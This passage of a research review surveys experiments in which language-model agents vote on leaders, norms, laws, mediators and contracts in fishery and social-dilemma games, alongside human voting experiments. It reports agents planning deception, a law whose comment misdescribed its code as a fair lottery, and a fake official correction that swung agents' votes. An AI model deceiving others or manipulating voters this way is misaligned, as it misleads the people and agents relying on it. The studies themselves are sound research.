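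Even the 17% reflects the makeup of the groups as well as the vote. An elected group contains four agents with assigned personalities, all of whom fish, whereas a fixed-leader group contains only one such agent. An altruistic candidate that loses the election still helps the group by catching little, and a competitive one still harms it by catching a lot. A cleaner test would keep the same eight agents and pick each cycle's leader at random.

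Losing an election did not stop competitive candidates from catching more fish than the others. In the GPT-4o groups with one candidate of each type and truthful prompting, competitive candidates took 11.5 tons per cycle, while altruistic and prosocial ones took about 4.7 each. The sustainable share from a full lake is 6.25 tons if the stock doubles. Groups with elected leaders also shared their catch less equally than groups with a fixed prosocial leader. On a scale where 1 means that every agent caught the same amount, GPT-4o groups with elected leaders scored 0.79 with truthful prompting, compared with 0.97 for groups with a fixed prosocial leader.

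An election may achieve almost nothing if enough of the candidates are selfish. In groups with one prosocial, one competitive and two individualistic candidates, the prosocial candidate generally won the most votes. But with GPT-4o and deceptive prompting, these groups lasted only 1.8 cycles, about as long as leaderless groups. The competitive member took 23.6 tons per cycle, nearly four times the sustainable share, and voters had no way to limit its catch even if they kept it out of office.

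### Prompted personalities

The assigned personalities also make the voters' task easier than it would be in practice. In groups with all four types, altruistic and prosocial candidates won most of the votes, and competitive ones often received none. Faulkner and colleagues interpret this as rational voting, but the voters may have needed little judgement to recognise a selfish candidate.

The prompt tells candidates to keep their exact orientation private, yet several sample agendas reveal it. One individualistic candidate says its primary goal is to maximise its own catch and proposes to create divisions among the other fishermen. Another, which has permission to deceive, says it will look for ways to "bend the rules in my favor without getting caught". A capable deceiver would copy the prosocial agenda and then overfish. The experiment therefore shows that language models tend to reject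 candidates who announce their selfishness, but it provides much less evidence about whether they can detect hidden selfishness.

The personalities also make it hard to tell why good leaders did well. The prompt tells a prosocial agent to pursue good outcomes for itself and others, so its moderate catches partly result from following that instruction. It matters just as much that the voters have no assigned personality. They start with the ordinary dispositions of a commercial language model, which may include a preference for fairness and sustainability. Faulkner and colleagues expect that giving every agent a personality would completely change the election dynamics.

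Prosocial leaders may not be best in every game. Faulkner and colleagues cite an earlier simulation of a Mars colony in which less altruistic leaders tended to keep the colony alive longer, possibly because they were better at pressing others to contribute. In AgentElect, candidates write an agenda and take part in a discussion, but have no power over anyone who ignores them. If leaders could impose fines, a group might need them to have different qualities, and a bad choice of leader would do more harm.

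### Voting on a norm

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) let agents vote on the rule itself. Ten villagers share a lake that holds up to 300 units of fish, and each needs a fixed amount per day to survive. Unlike in GovSim, the agents are not told in the prompt how the stock grows or how a catch depends on effort, so they have to work this out from what happens to them and to the others.

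In each round, an agent chooses a fishing effort between 0 and 1 and may punish another villager by reducing its payoff. It then updates its personal strategy and proposes a policy for the community in a sentence or so. The agents vote on the proposals by copying out the one they prefer, and the winning text appears in every agent's prompt in the next round. The procedure takes two model calls per agent per round, so it uses less compute than a long discussion.

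The vote is not binding, but a villager that ignores the policy risks punishment. The agents themselves judge what counts as a violation, so this arrangement lies between a purely advisory vote and enforcement by the environment. Under the published parameters, an agent loses nothing by punishing another, so the agents do not face the second-order free-rider problem.

Gupta and colleagues tested seven models with slow or fast fish growth. At the start, all, half or none of the agents had an altruistic strategy, such as preserving the lake for future generations, and the rest had a selfish one, such as taking as much as possible before others did. Each condition had ten runs of up to 50 rounds, and a run counted as a collapse as soon as the fish ran out or an agent starved.

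With slow growth, groups of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer if they started with altruistic strategies, while groups of smaller models collapsed early whatever strategies they started with. With fast growth, DeepSeek-R1 groups lasted the longest and often reached the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups typically lasted about 30 rounds. Groups of smaller models often did better with selfish strategies when growth was fast, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved.

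The winning norms may partly explain DeepSeek-R1's success. In an example with fast growth, DeepSeek-R1's and GPT-4o's agents both began with a policy of full effort, but DeepSeek-R1's had reduced it to 0.6 by round 10, while GPT-4o's reached 0.6 only around round 30. Under DeepSeek-R1's later policies, richer villagers were also supposed to pay into a common pool for poorer ones. The agents have no action for making such payments, so this part of the policy, like the fines in AgentElect's agendas, could not take effect.

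### Separating the norm from the vote

To find out what kept groups alive, Gupta and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B without the proposal and vote, without social learning, or without both. In social learning, agents observe their peers' results and may imitate successful peers. The paper gives averages for three of the four combinations and for all runs together, which implies an average of about 23 for the complete system.

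| Version | Average survival in rounds |
|---|---|
| Vote and social learning | about 23 |
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Social learning only | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

Adding the vote increased survival by about 11 rounds without social learning and by about 5 with it. Social learning added little by itself and seems to have reduced survival when combined with the vote. Gupta and colleagues suggest that social learning can make groups unstable because agents copy neighbours who profit from overfishing in the short term.

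How much the vote helped depended strongly on the model. With the vote alone, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B lasted 32.3 rounds on average, but GPT-4o lasted 16.7, hardly more than the average for all three models with neither part.

This is stronger evidence than AgentElect provides, because the groups with and without the vote had the same mix of starting strategies. But removing the vote also removed the shared written norm, which gave agents a common target for their effort and a common standard for deciding whom to punish. The experiment therefore measures the value of a shared norm that the agents wrote themselves. To isolate the effect of the vote, the experimenters would have to compare it with another way of choosing among the same proposals, such as drawing one at random.

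### Advisory votes under stronger temptation

An advisory vote can work in these fisheries because language models often follow a reasonable plan when they read one, and because restraint can be beneficial in the long run. Either condition may fail for agents that learn from their own rewards.

AgentElect's short runs illustrate how training could erode the models' initial restraint. If eight agents share a full lake that doubles every cycle, an agent that takes its sustainable share of 6.25 tons each cycle earns 37.5 tons over six cycles. One that takes everything the others leave in the first cycle earns 56.25 tons. The prompt describes the goal as long-run income over many months, so most agents have no reason to plan for an end after six. But a reinforcement learner that repeatedly played six-cycle games would learn that emptying the lake earns more, whatever the elected leader recommended.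 Piche and colleagues saw a similar loss of restraint when they trained language models in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

Newer models may also change the results in either direction. If they can calculate a sustainable catch without help, an agenda that sets a quota adds less. The survival times of the leaderless Gemini groups already suggest this. Newer models may also write more convincing agendas for policies they do not intend to follow. Both studies used models that their developers have since replaced, and neither trained the agents on the outcomes of their votes.

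If a competitive agent loses the election and overfishes anyway, the more direct remedy is to let the group limit its catch. Rehm does this by giving agents in the same fishery the power to pass binding laws.

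## Experiments in which language-model agents vote on binding laws, mediators and contracts

GovSim-SelfGovern, Rehm's version of the GovSim fishery, lets the agents write laws that the software enforces. In *CoopEval*, the agents can still act alone, but they vote on a mediator or a contract that can make cooperation the more profitable choice.

### Laws written as computer programs

Five agents, all running the same model, share a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each needs 7 fish per round. An agent that catches fewer draws on its savings, and when these run out it starves and leaves the game for good. After each harvest, the agents talk and make laws in four steps:

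1. Each agent may write one law as a short Python program. The program can set catch limits and penalties, move fish between the agents' accounts and a common treasury, or remove a member.
2. A checker runs the program on a copy of the game. It rejects laws that create or destroy resources, and laws that set an agent's catch limit too low for it to survive. The author may revise a rejected law twice.
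3. The agents vote. The ballot shows a one-sentence summary, which the model itself writes, and a list of effects from the test run, such as new catch limits or the names of removed members. It does not show the code.
4. A law that wins a majority takes effect and runs again every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

Rehm compared groups that could make laws with groups that could only talk, in three lakes that can hold different amounts of fish. The test covered eight models with five runs each, so every percentage below is based on 40 runs. A run counts as a success if the group lasts all 12 rounds and nobody starves.

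| Lake | Capacity | Sustainable catch at the end | Needed by five agents | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | 100 throughout | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Strained | Falls from 100 to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal | Falls from 100 to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

In the ample lake, laws raised the number of successful groups from 21 to 30. If laws made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 3.5% of the time. But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for them raises the figure to 21.1%, so the evidence for a benefit is weak. The effect also varied between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes to four out of five, while Mistral Small 4 dropped from three to one. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded every time without laws, so laws could not improve its success rate.

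Most of the laws that passed in the ample lake (160 of 226) set catch limits. An enforced catch limit works much like the binding vote on a uniform contribution in the public goods game, because no agent can overfish while the others hold back. Comparing groups with and without laws does not isolate the effect of voting, because the groups with laws also had written rules and enforcement, which the other groups lacked. A single agent that set the same limits might have done just as well in the ample lake, but Rehm tested rule by a single agent only in the fatal lake.

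### Laws that remove a member

The fatal lake can feed four agents but not five. Catch limits can't solve this, because the checker rejects any limit that would leave an agent short of its 7 fish. Unless the group has fish stored outside the lake, it has to remove someone or let someone starve.

The agents thought of this often enough. Across the three lakes they made 2,171 valid proposals, of which about a quarter passed.

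| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Exile, with the victim named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Exile, with nobody named yet | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Rehm concludes that the groups failed in voting on laws, not in drafting them. But many of the rejected laws were poor. In the fatal lake, 91 of the 118 exile laws that named victims would have removed at least two agents, often including the agent that wrote the law. Agents that would have been exiled voted yes 6% of the time. Those that would have stayed voted yes only 18% of the time, so self-interest alone does not explain the rejections.

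Only one of these 91 laws passed. It was described in its accompanying comment as a fair lottery, but the code ranked the agents by how long they had been in the game. All five had started together, so the program kept the first one on the list and removed the other four, three of whom had voted for the law. The remaining agent reached the last round without starving, which made this the only successful run with laws in the fatal lake.

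Self-interest shows more clearly in how agents voted on laws they had written themselves. Almost all exile laws (98%) use an impersonal criterion, such as the size of the last catch, and the test run then shows which agents it selects. Agents voted for their own law 66% of the time when it selected others and 19% when it selected them. These figures exclude the runs with extended reasoning, in which agents supported their own laws more often but showed the same gap.

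### A single ruler, extended reasoning and a reserve

Rehm then changed one thing at a time in the fatal lake. In one version, a single agent could enact laws without a vote. In another, the models reasoned at length before they proposed and voted. In a third, the treasury started with 100 units that the agents could pay out by passing a law.

| Version | Successful runs out of 40 | Exile laws passed | Average number of agents left, if the stock lasted |
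|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 5 of 147 | 1.8 |
| Single ruler | 6 | 32 of 32 | 1.7 |
| Extended reasoning | 11 | 47 of 156 | 2.2 |
| Reserve | 11 | 5 of 49 | 4.3 |

The single-ruler version comes closest to testing the effect of voting, because it keeps the laws and their enforcement but removes the ballot. The ruler did somewhat better than the majority, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.062 before any correction). All six successes came from two of the eight models, Qwen 3.5 122B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ruler also had less to lose, since the checker did not allow laws that removed the ruler. Rulers enacted slightly fewer laws per run than majorities (3.3 against 3.7), so Rehm cannot separate the effect of concentrated power from the effect of enacting fewer laws.

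Extended reasoning made the agents more willing to pass laws of every kind. They approved 62% of all proposals in the fatal lake, up from 24%. All eleven successes involved removing members, and the groups usually removed more than they had to, since the lake could have fed four. However, reasoning shortened the average survival of groups running Qwen 3.5 Flash from 10.4 rounds to 2.8.

The reserve was a gentler solution, since ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. The fatal lake falls short by 7 fish per round, so the treasury's reserve of 100 units would cover the gap for 14 rounds. The other 29 groups failed even though they had enough for everyone, partly because the treasury pays out nothing until the agents pass a working law. One law that passed added money to poor agents' accounts without deducting it from the treasury. The error didn't show up in the test run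 because no agent needed help at that moment. When an agent later did, the software cancelled the payment.

Reasoning and the reserve have equal success rates only because the measure counts a group that exiles four of its five members as a success, the same as a group that keeps all five. For a designer who cares about total welfare, the reserve did better.

Removing members early may also work better than removing them late. All seven groups that first removed a member in the opening three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six that waited until the second half of the game. But the samples are small, and groups that legislate early may be better organised in other ways.

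### How the ballot presents a removal

Some laws remove members only under a condition that does not yet hold, so the test run removes nobody and the ballot lists nobody to be removed. Such laws passed more often, and Rehm therefore ran a controlled test with single ballots outside the game, using a law that one group had passed. Once the stock falls to a certain threshold, this law cuts everyone's catch to the minimum and removes any agent whose last catch and savings total less than 7.

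In the first version of the test, the threshold was slightly above the current stock, so the law removed an agent at once, and the ballot named that agent. The models approved this version on 8% of ballots. In the second version, the threshold was 10 fish, so the law had no immediate effect. The models approved it on 55% of ballots.

Two thirds of the voters who saw the summary of the second version mentioned the removal when they explained their vote. Replacing the summary with the full program lowered approval of both versions, to 4% and 35%, but left a wide gap.

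The two versions are not equally harmful, although Rehm describes them as the same removal with different timing. A law that acts only when the stock falls to 10 may never remove anyone. In the live games, a removal followed 28 of the 31 exile laws that named a victim when they passed, but only 24 of the 66 that did not. A sensible voter could therefore reject the first version and accept the second.

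A follow-up test separated the effect of the removal's timing from the effect of naming the victim. The table shows how often the models approved each version.

| When the removal happens | Does the ballot name the agent? | Another agent is removed | The voter is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | No | 16% | 14% |
| At once | Yes | 15% | 4% |
| Only in a later crisis | No | 56% | 54% |
| Only in a later crisis | Yes | 51% | 15% |

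For a given timing, the law is the same and only the ballot differs. Naming another agent made little difference on average. Naming the voter cut approval of a later removal from 54% to 15%, although the voter could have worked out from the listed catches that it was the one at risk. Agents can agree more easily on a rule that harms some agents if they don't notice whom it will harm, much as they can agree more easily on a welfare function before they know their roles.

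Short notes in the prompt changed the votes just as much. Rehm ran 5,760 further ballots on a simpler law that immediately removes one named agent. In the fatal lake, models voted for their own removal 34% of the time without a note. A note praising sacrifice for the community raised this to 91%, and a note telling the agent to put its own survival first lowered it to 2.5%. The first note also directly endorsed removal and promised a reward at the end, so its effect can't be attributed to a sense of duty alone.

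Averaged over the three lakes, approval for removing another agent fell from 50% to 40% when a note stated that the removed agent would not survive. It fell to 22.5% when a note required evidence of a violation and a prior warning. The voters' approval thus depended more on fair procedure than on the harm to the removed agent.

False information can have an even larger effect. In a small test with Qwen 3.5 Flash and a lake that could feed everyone, Rehm searched for a message that would reverse the vote. The most effective one was a fake official correction stating that the lake could not feed everyone, and that the agent to be removed had agreed and would receive support afterwards. Approval rose from 3 of 40 ballots to 37 of 40.

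Whoever writes the ballot has considerable power over the result, even under a fair voting rule. Voting theory usually assumes that voters know how each option would affect them. In GovSim-SelfGovern, voters have to rely on a summary and a test run, both of which can omit the most important effect.

### Voting on a mediator or a contract

*CoopEval* tests six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, on four social dilemmas. Two of these are the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game in which the pot grows by half. In the Trust Game, one player decides how much to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price, and the one with the lower price gains at the other's expense.

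The prompts tell each agent to maximise its own points. Without any mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, though in the public goods game it kept its unit about 80% of the time.

In the two mechanisms that involve a vote, each agent first designs a mediator or a contract. The agents then choose among the proposals by approval voting, with ties broken at random. The vote does not bind anyone, because each agent then decides whether to let the winning mediator move on its behalf or, with contracts, whether to sign the winning one. A contract takes effect only if everyone signs.

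A mediator plays the same action for every agent that delegates to it. If every agent delegates, a good mediator contributes their units, as in the five-agent example. Otherwise, it keeps the delegating agents' units for them.

A contract attaches a payment to each action. In the three-player public goods game, each contributed unit returns 0.5 to every player, so a contributor loses 0.5 per unit. Suppose a contract gives each contributor 1 point, 0.5 from each of the other two players. Contributing then raises an agent's payoff by 0.5 whatever the others do. If all three contribute, the payments cancel and each earns 1.5, compared with 1 if nobody contributes.

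### Why these mechanisms can sustain cooperation

*CoopEval* combines known results into one theorem. If some combination of actions in a game gives every player a strictly higher payoff than a Nash equilibrium does, then with a mediator or a contract the players can reach those higher payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In this stricter kind of Nash equilibrium, no player could gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game, including points that normal play never reaches.

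The theorem also covers repeated play, and a reputation system with complete records, if another round is likely enough. Players cooperate until someone defects, then return to the old equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a defector gains 1 point immediately and loses 1 in every later round. If each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, there are four later rounds on average, so a defector loses an average of 4 points after gaining 1.

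For mediators, the proof uses one particular plan: play the better actions if everyone delegates, and otherwise play the old equilibrium for those who did. Every agent proposes this mediator, approves no other, and delegates to no other. The proof works backwards from the end of the game:

1. If this mediator has won, the others will delegate to it. An agent that stays out faces opponents who play the old equilibrium, so it earns no more than its old payoff. Delegating earns more.
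2. If a different mediator has won, the others will ignore it and play the old equilibrium. The agent's best reply is to do the same.
3. Only the first case leaves anyone better off, so an agent has no reason to propose or approve a different mediator.

The proof for contracts follows the same steps, with payments large enough to outweigh anything an agent could gain by deviating.

The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but does not guarantee it, because universal defection is still an equilibrium under every one of these mechanisms. An agent gains nothing by delegating to a mediator if nobody else does, and signing a contract has no effect if the others refuse to sign. A reinforcement learner would therefore face the same obstacle as in a unanimous vote.

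An appendix to *CoopEval* lists three arrangements that cannot resolve these dilemmas at all:

- Players exchange non-binding messages before they choose.
- One player commits to a strategy first, and the others observe it.
- A third party recommends an action to each player.

Defection remains the dominant action in all three, as it does after an advisory vote, which amounts to a round of messages followed by a recommendation.

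### How much the agents cooperated

Under the theorem, the mechanisms are equally capable, but the models did far better with some than with others. In the table below, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The public goods column uses the same scale for that game alone.

| Mechanism | All four dilemmas | Public goods game | All four, after selection |
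|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' full records | 23% | 10% | not measured |
| Reputation, with short records | 32% | 17% | not measured |
| Repetition | 59% | 33% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 47% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 88% | 100% |

The first two columns of figures average over every possible mix of the six models. The last column simulates users switching to the models that earn the most. Over 1,000 steps, each model's share of the population grows or shrinks with its payoff. Without a mechanism, this selection removes the remaining cooperators. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removes the models that defect or misunderstand the rules.

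This is encouraging because selfish incentives now promote cooperation. But selection among six finished models is a much weaker test than training. Selection can only favour strategies that one of the six already plays, whereas a model trained on its own payoffs could discover new ways to exploit the others.

Mediation did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, even when a good mediator was available. The models signed the winning contract more reliably. But even with contracts, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B failed to coordinate on the better equilibrium in a Stag Hunt, which *CoopEval* added as a baseline.

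Contracts can also shift points between agents. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had kept their unit, while Qwen3-30B earned 1.78, more than it would have earned under full cooperation. The figure for Claude is very uncertain because *CoopEval* ran each combination of models only three times. It still shows that an agent can approve and sign a contract that leaves it worse off, even if the group total is high.

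### What the vote contributed

*CoopEval* used approval voting throughout and never compared it with another rule, so the effect of approval voting itself is unknown. The vote is useful because agents choosing freely among several similar mediators might delegate to different ones. Any method that picks a single proposal, including a random draw, would prevent this.

The theorem does not depend on approval voting either. In the equilibrium it describes, every agent proposes the same mediator, so a random draw from the proposals would also select that mediator. An agent that proposed a different one would only risk getting a mediator that the others ignore.

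The proposals in the experiment did differ, so a vote could help by filtering out bad ones. In the public goods game, however, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least weakly dominant. A random draw would therefore have picked a good contract 94% of the time, and even a perfect voting rule could have raised that by only six percentage points.

Mediators left more room for voting to help. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, 80 to 89% of the proposed mediators made full delegation an equilibrium, but only around 60 to 70% did in the public goods game. If good and bad proposals in that game were spread at random, at least one of three would be good about 95% of the time, so a group that always recognised a good one would do much better than a random draw.

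It is less clear whether the models recognised it. In most combinations of game and mechanism, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70 to 90% of the time. Mediation in the public goods game was one of two exceptions. To measure the vote's effect, an experimenter could collect the same proposals and select the winner by approval voting in some runs, by plurality in others and at random in the rest.

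### Choosing to join a group with sanctions

Agents can also choose rules individually. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, models playing a public goods game each choose whether to join a group with sanctions. These choices are not counted as votes, and a model that joins subjects only itself to the sanctions. As in other opt-in schemes, the agents that most need a constraint can therefore decline it.

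Reasoning models tended to free-ride in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, whereas extended reasoning helped groups survive in the fatal lake. *CoopEval* offers a possible explanation. It used a language model to classify the reasons agents gave for their moves. Under every mechanism, the most common reasons were maximising their own payoff and finding an equilibrium strategy. A model that reasons well in this way will free-ride in an ordinary public goods game but contribute once a contract makes that the better choice.

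The results for GPT-4o fit this explanation. It was the only model that often cooperated without a mechanism, yet it earned the least of the six under both mediation and contracts. It sometimes worked out that delegating was its best move but then chose at random to stay unpredictable.

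## Experiments with human groups on voting and cooperation

Most experiments with artificial agents compare a group that votes on a rule with a group that has no rule, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from voting. Economists and psychologists have made finer comparisons with people, by randomly assigning participants to vote or to decide alone and by imposing on some groups the rule that other groups chose. The results matter for artificial agents because designers copy these institutions, and because language models learn from human writing and may share some human reactions. But people often care about fairness and the welfare of strangers, whereas a reinforcement learner takes these into account only if its reward includes them.

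### A median vote on a resource for later groups

In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) designed a game in which selfish voters have no reason to show restraint. Five people share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or less in total, the pool refills for a new group of five, the next generation. If they take more, all later generations get nothing. After each generation, there is an 80% chance that another follows. The fair share is 10 units, and anyone who takes more gains at the expense of people who cannot retaliate. According to Evonomics, the participants were workers hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

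In the first 20 games, each person decided alone. Although 68% took 10 units or less, a few greedy members exhausted most pools. Of the 18 games that went on to a second generation, only four still had a pool, and no pool reached the fourth generation. In another 20 games, each person voted for an amount and everyone had to take the median of the votes. All 20 pools lasted until the game ended.

Hauser and colleagues give two reasons for this. Three moderate voters can overrule two greedy ones, and conditional cooperators, who hold back only if others do, no longer have to fear being exploited. Under voting, the share of participants who chose 10 units or less rose from 68% to 88%. A simplified calculation, which assumes that everyone independently chooses either 10 or 20 units, shows how much each reason contributes.

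| Share choosing 10 units | Who decides | Pool survives one generation | Pool survives 15 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | Each person alone | 15% | Practically never |
| 68% | Median vote | 81% | 4% |
| 88% | Median vote | 99% | 81% |

The median rule accounts for most of the improvement within a single generation, but the pool lasts for many generations only if more people also choose to limit what they take. The last figure is close to the 84% that Hauser and colleagues obtained by resampling their participants' decisions.

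Reassurance may be only one reason more people chose restraint. Someone who decides alone gives up 10 units by taking 10 instead of 20. Someone who votes for restraint gives up those units as a result of their vote only if the other four voters split two to two, which happens about 7% of the time when 88% favour restraint. Voting for restraint therefore reduces the voter's take by 0.7 units on average, and some people may vote for restraint who would not practise it if they had to give up the full 10 units.

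Voting also worked much better than individual decisions when another generation was less likely or when the group could take only 40 or 30 units without exhausting the pool. Lowering this limit by 10 units reduced a pool's chance of survival by 14.6 percentage points.

Voting worked much less well when it bound only some members. In another 20 games, three people followed the median of their own votes, while the other two took what they liked without knowing the result. In the resampled data, 1.5% of pools survived 15 generations, which implies that about 76% of the remaining pools survived each generation. A partial vote can therefore look fairly successful in a short experiment and still fail in the long run.

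Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, tested a different remedy, peer punishment, in a laboratory version of the game. Groups that relied on voluntary contributions seldom provided enough for later generations. Letting members punish others in their own generation helped only partly.

### What changes when the voters are selfish learners

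In the five-agent public goods game, a binding vote works for selfish agents because each earns more when everyone contributes. In the intergenerational game, each earns 20 units if the median is 20 and only 10 if the median is 10. Five reinforcement learners rewarded only for what they earn in their own generation would therefore tend to learn to empty the pool, and the median rule would not stop them.

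The rule can still constrain a selfish minority when most agents favour restraint. This may be true of groups of language models, since many initially tend to preserve a shared resource. If training then rewards each agent for its own catch, this protection could weaken slowly at first and then quickly. Voting for 20 units earns an agent only 0.7 units more on average when 88% of the others vote for restraint, but 3.75 more when half of them do, because the agent's vote then decides the result much more often.

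Longer-lived agents would not need to be generous to conserve the pool. An agent that stays for every generation would play five rounds on average, so a lasting limit of 10 units per round would earn it 50 in total, compared with 20 from emptying the pool at once. A fishery whose agents remain from month to month is closer to this case.

Another option is to have some voters represent future generations. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* describes an experiment in which groups of three became more sustainable when one member was asked to act as a deputy for future generations. A human deputy can persuade the other members. With learning agents, a designer could reward some of them for what the group leaves to future generations, but if the rest remain selfish and cannot be persuaded, a median vote among five would need three such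 deputies.

### The effect of having chosen a rule

A vote might also change how people behave under the rule it selects. Several earlier experiments had found that punishments and rewards work better in groups that vote for them. But these groups may contain more cooperative people to begin with, so this difference does not prove that voting had any effect.

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, solved this problem by having a computer override some of the votes at random. They divided 276 students at Brown University into groups of four. The students played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, changing partners within their group. Each group then voted on a fine of 12 points for anyone who defected against a cooperator. In some groups the computer applied the majority's decision, and in others it ignored the votes and decided at random whether to impose the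 fine. The students learned whether the computer had used their votes, then played ten more rounds.

| Own choice | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 10 |
| Defect without the fine | 60 | 40 |
| Defect with the fine | 48 | 40 |

In the first round after the vote, 72% cooperated if their group had chosen the fine and 50% if the computer had imposed it. The fairer comparison is between people who had voted the same way. Among those who had voted for the fine, 82% cooperated when the group had chosen it and 58% when the computer had. Those who had voted against it cooperated at about the same rate in both cases (41% and 42%, respectively).

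Groups that adopted the fine by vote cooperated 55 percentage points more than groups that rejected it. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute most of this difference, 36 points, to the fine itself, 14 to the group having chosen it, and 4 to differences between the people in these groups (the figures add up to 54 because of rounding). The fine's effect was thus 40% larger when the group had chosen it.

One possible explanation is that people learn from a successful vote that their partners support the fine. To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues ran sessions with another 148 students, in which the computer nearly always decided but announced whether at least two or at most two members had voted for the fine. Among supporters who knew that at least two had voted for it, 62.5% cooperated under an imposed fine, still well below 82%. This information could account for only about a fifth of the effect.

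*The Democracy Effect* reanalyses the 2010 data with a different statistical method and confirms the result. It finds no such effect in a second experiment, in which people's pay for a task did not depend on anyone else's effort. This fits the idea that choosing a rule together helps people coordinate, since the second experiment required no coordination. But the two experiments also differ in other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive.

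A rule's origin should not affect a Q-learner's behavior, since the fine is the same size whether a majority or a computer imposed it. The origin could matter only if the learner observed it and other agents behaved differently because of it.

The students' cooperation would also be hard to sustain among learning agents. With this fine, cooperating earns more than defecting only if the partner cooperates more than 94% of the time. In groups that had chosen the fine, students cooperated 72% of the time, and at that rate an agent would earn about 39 points by cooperating and 46 by defecting. Agents that kept searching for higher rewards would therefore gradually return to defecting. A designer could avoid this by fining every defection heavily enough, including defection against another defector.

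Language-model agents could more plausibly react to having a say, because their training data describe many people who feel bound by decisions they took part in. Researchers could test this with almost the same design. Every group would vote on a law, and the software would sometimes replace the result with a random draw. Researchers would then compare agents that cast the same vote and face the same law, but differ in whether they are told that the vote or the draw chose it. A difference in behavior would show that the models react to having a say, though this reaction might disappear if training rewarded agents only for their own payoffs.

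### Voting against a rule that would help

A group that chooses its own rules can benefit only if it chooses good ones. *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2018) gave students a choice between a Prisoner's Dilemma and the same game with a tax of 1 on cooperating and 4 on defecting.

| What the two players do | Payoff without the tax | Payoff with the tax |
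|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 each | 8 each |
| One cooperates, one defects | 3 and 11 | 2 and 7 |
| Both defect | 5 each | 1 each |

The tax lowers every payoff in the table, but it also makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does. Without the tax, selfish players defect and earn 5. With it, they cooperate and earn 8. The gain of 3 has three parts:

- If both players kept defecting, the tax would cost each of them 4.
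- By switching to cooperation, a player recovers 1.
- When the other player switches too, the first player gains another 6.

A voter who overlooks how the tax affects cooperation will reject the tax. Of the 768 students who took part, 528 had a say in which game to play, and 53.6% of them chose the one without the tax. In the groups that made a choice, 96% cooperated with the tax and 23% without it. Rejecting the tax was a mistake, because average earnings in these groups were 7.74 points with it and 5.90 without it.

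Students who had started without the tax expected it to raise the other players' cooperation by 35 percentage points, while the actual increase was 76. Those who expected the smallest change were the most likely to vote against the tax. To test whether these beliefs caused the votes, Dal Bó and colleagues showed another 192 students results from different earlier groups. Among students who saw groups that had cooperated equally often with and without the tax, 76% voted against it, compared with 42% of those who saw groups that had cooperated much more with the tax.

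The result does not seem to come from a dislike of taxes or change. When students started with the taxed game and the instructions described the alternative as a subsidy, half of them still chose the dilemma. The result also does not depend on majority voting, since 53% rejected the tax when a randomly chosen member's decision applied to the whole group.

Experience made participants more willing to accept the tax. When groups voted before every round, opposition fell from 51% to 28% over five votes, and by the end only 10% of participants were still playing without the tax. Many of the remaining opponents had already played the game with the tax and seen much more cooperation in it. In a survey of related experiments, Dal Bó also reports that support for efficient institutions may depend on how well voters understand the game.

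Artificial agents can make a similar mistake for a different reason. The students adjusted to the tax at once but failed to predict that others would do the same. A Q-learner makes no such prediction and learns about the tax only from its rewards. If five learners have settled on defection and try the tax for one round, their payoffs fall from 5 to 1, and each lowers its estimate for voting yes. If all of them cooperate with the same probability, they earn more with the tax than they did by defecting without it only once that probability exceeds 57%. Frequent votes, which helped the students, could therefore make learners abandon a good law before it has time to work. Keeping each law in force long enough for behaviour to adjust, and judging it by the later rounds, would prevent this.

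Language-model agents can try to predict how others will react to a law, but the information they get when voting may not help them do so. The test run in Rehm's fishery shows voters a law's immediate effects, but not how agents will respond over time. A designer could run a longer simulation in which the agents adapt, then show voters the result. The students' reaction to information about earlier groups suggests that this would matter if the simulation is accurate.

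Changing the policy is another approach. In *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026) designed "priority policies", whose incentives make a reform attractive even to voters who underestimate how others will adjust. In their experiment, a tax like the one above won 27.5% support. Adding priority incentives raised this to 41.7%, and a policy based entirely on priority won 70%. Most of the difference came from the biased voters. For learning agents, the equivalent would be a law that raises payoffs from the first round, before anyone has changed their behaviour.

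### A redistribution rule trained to win votes

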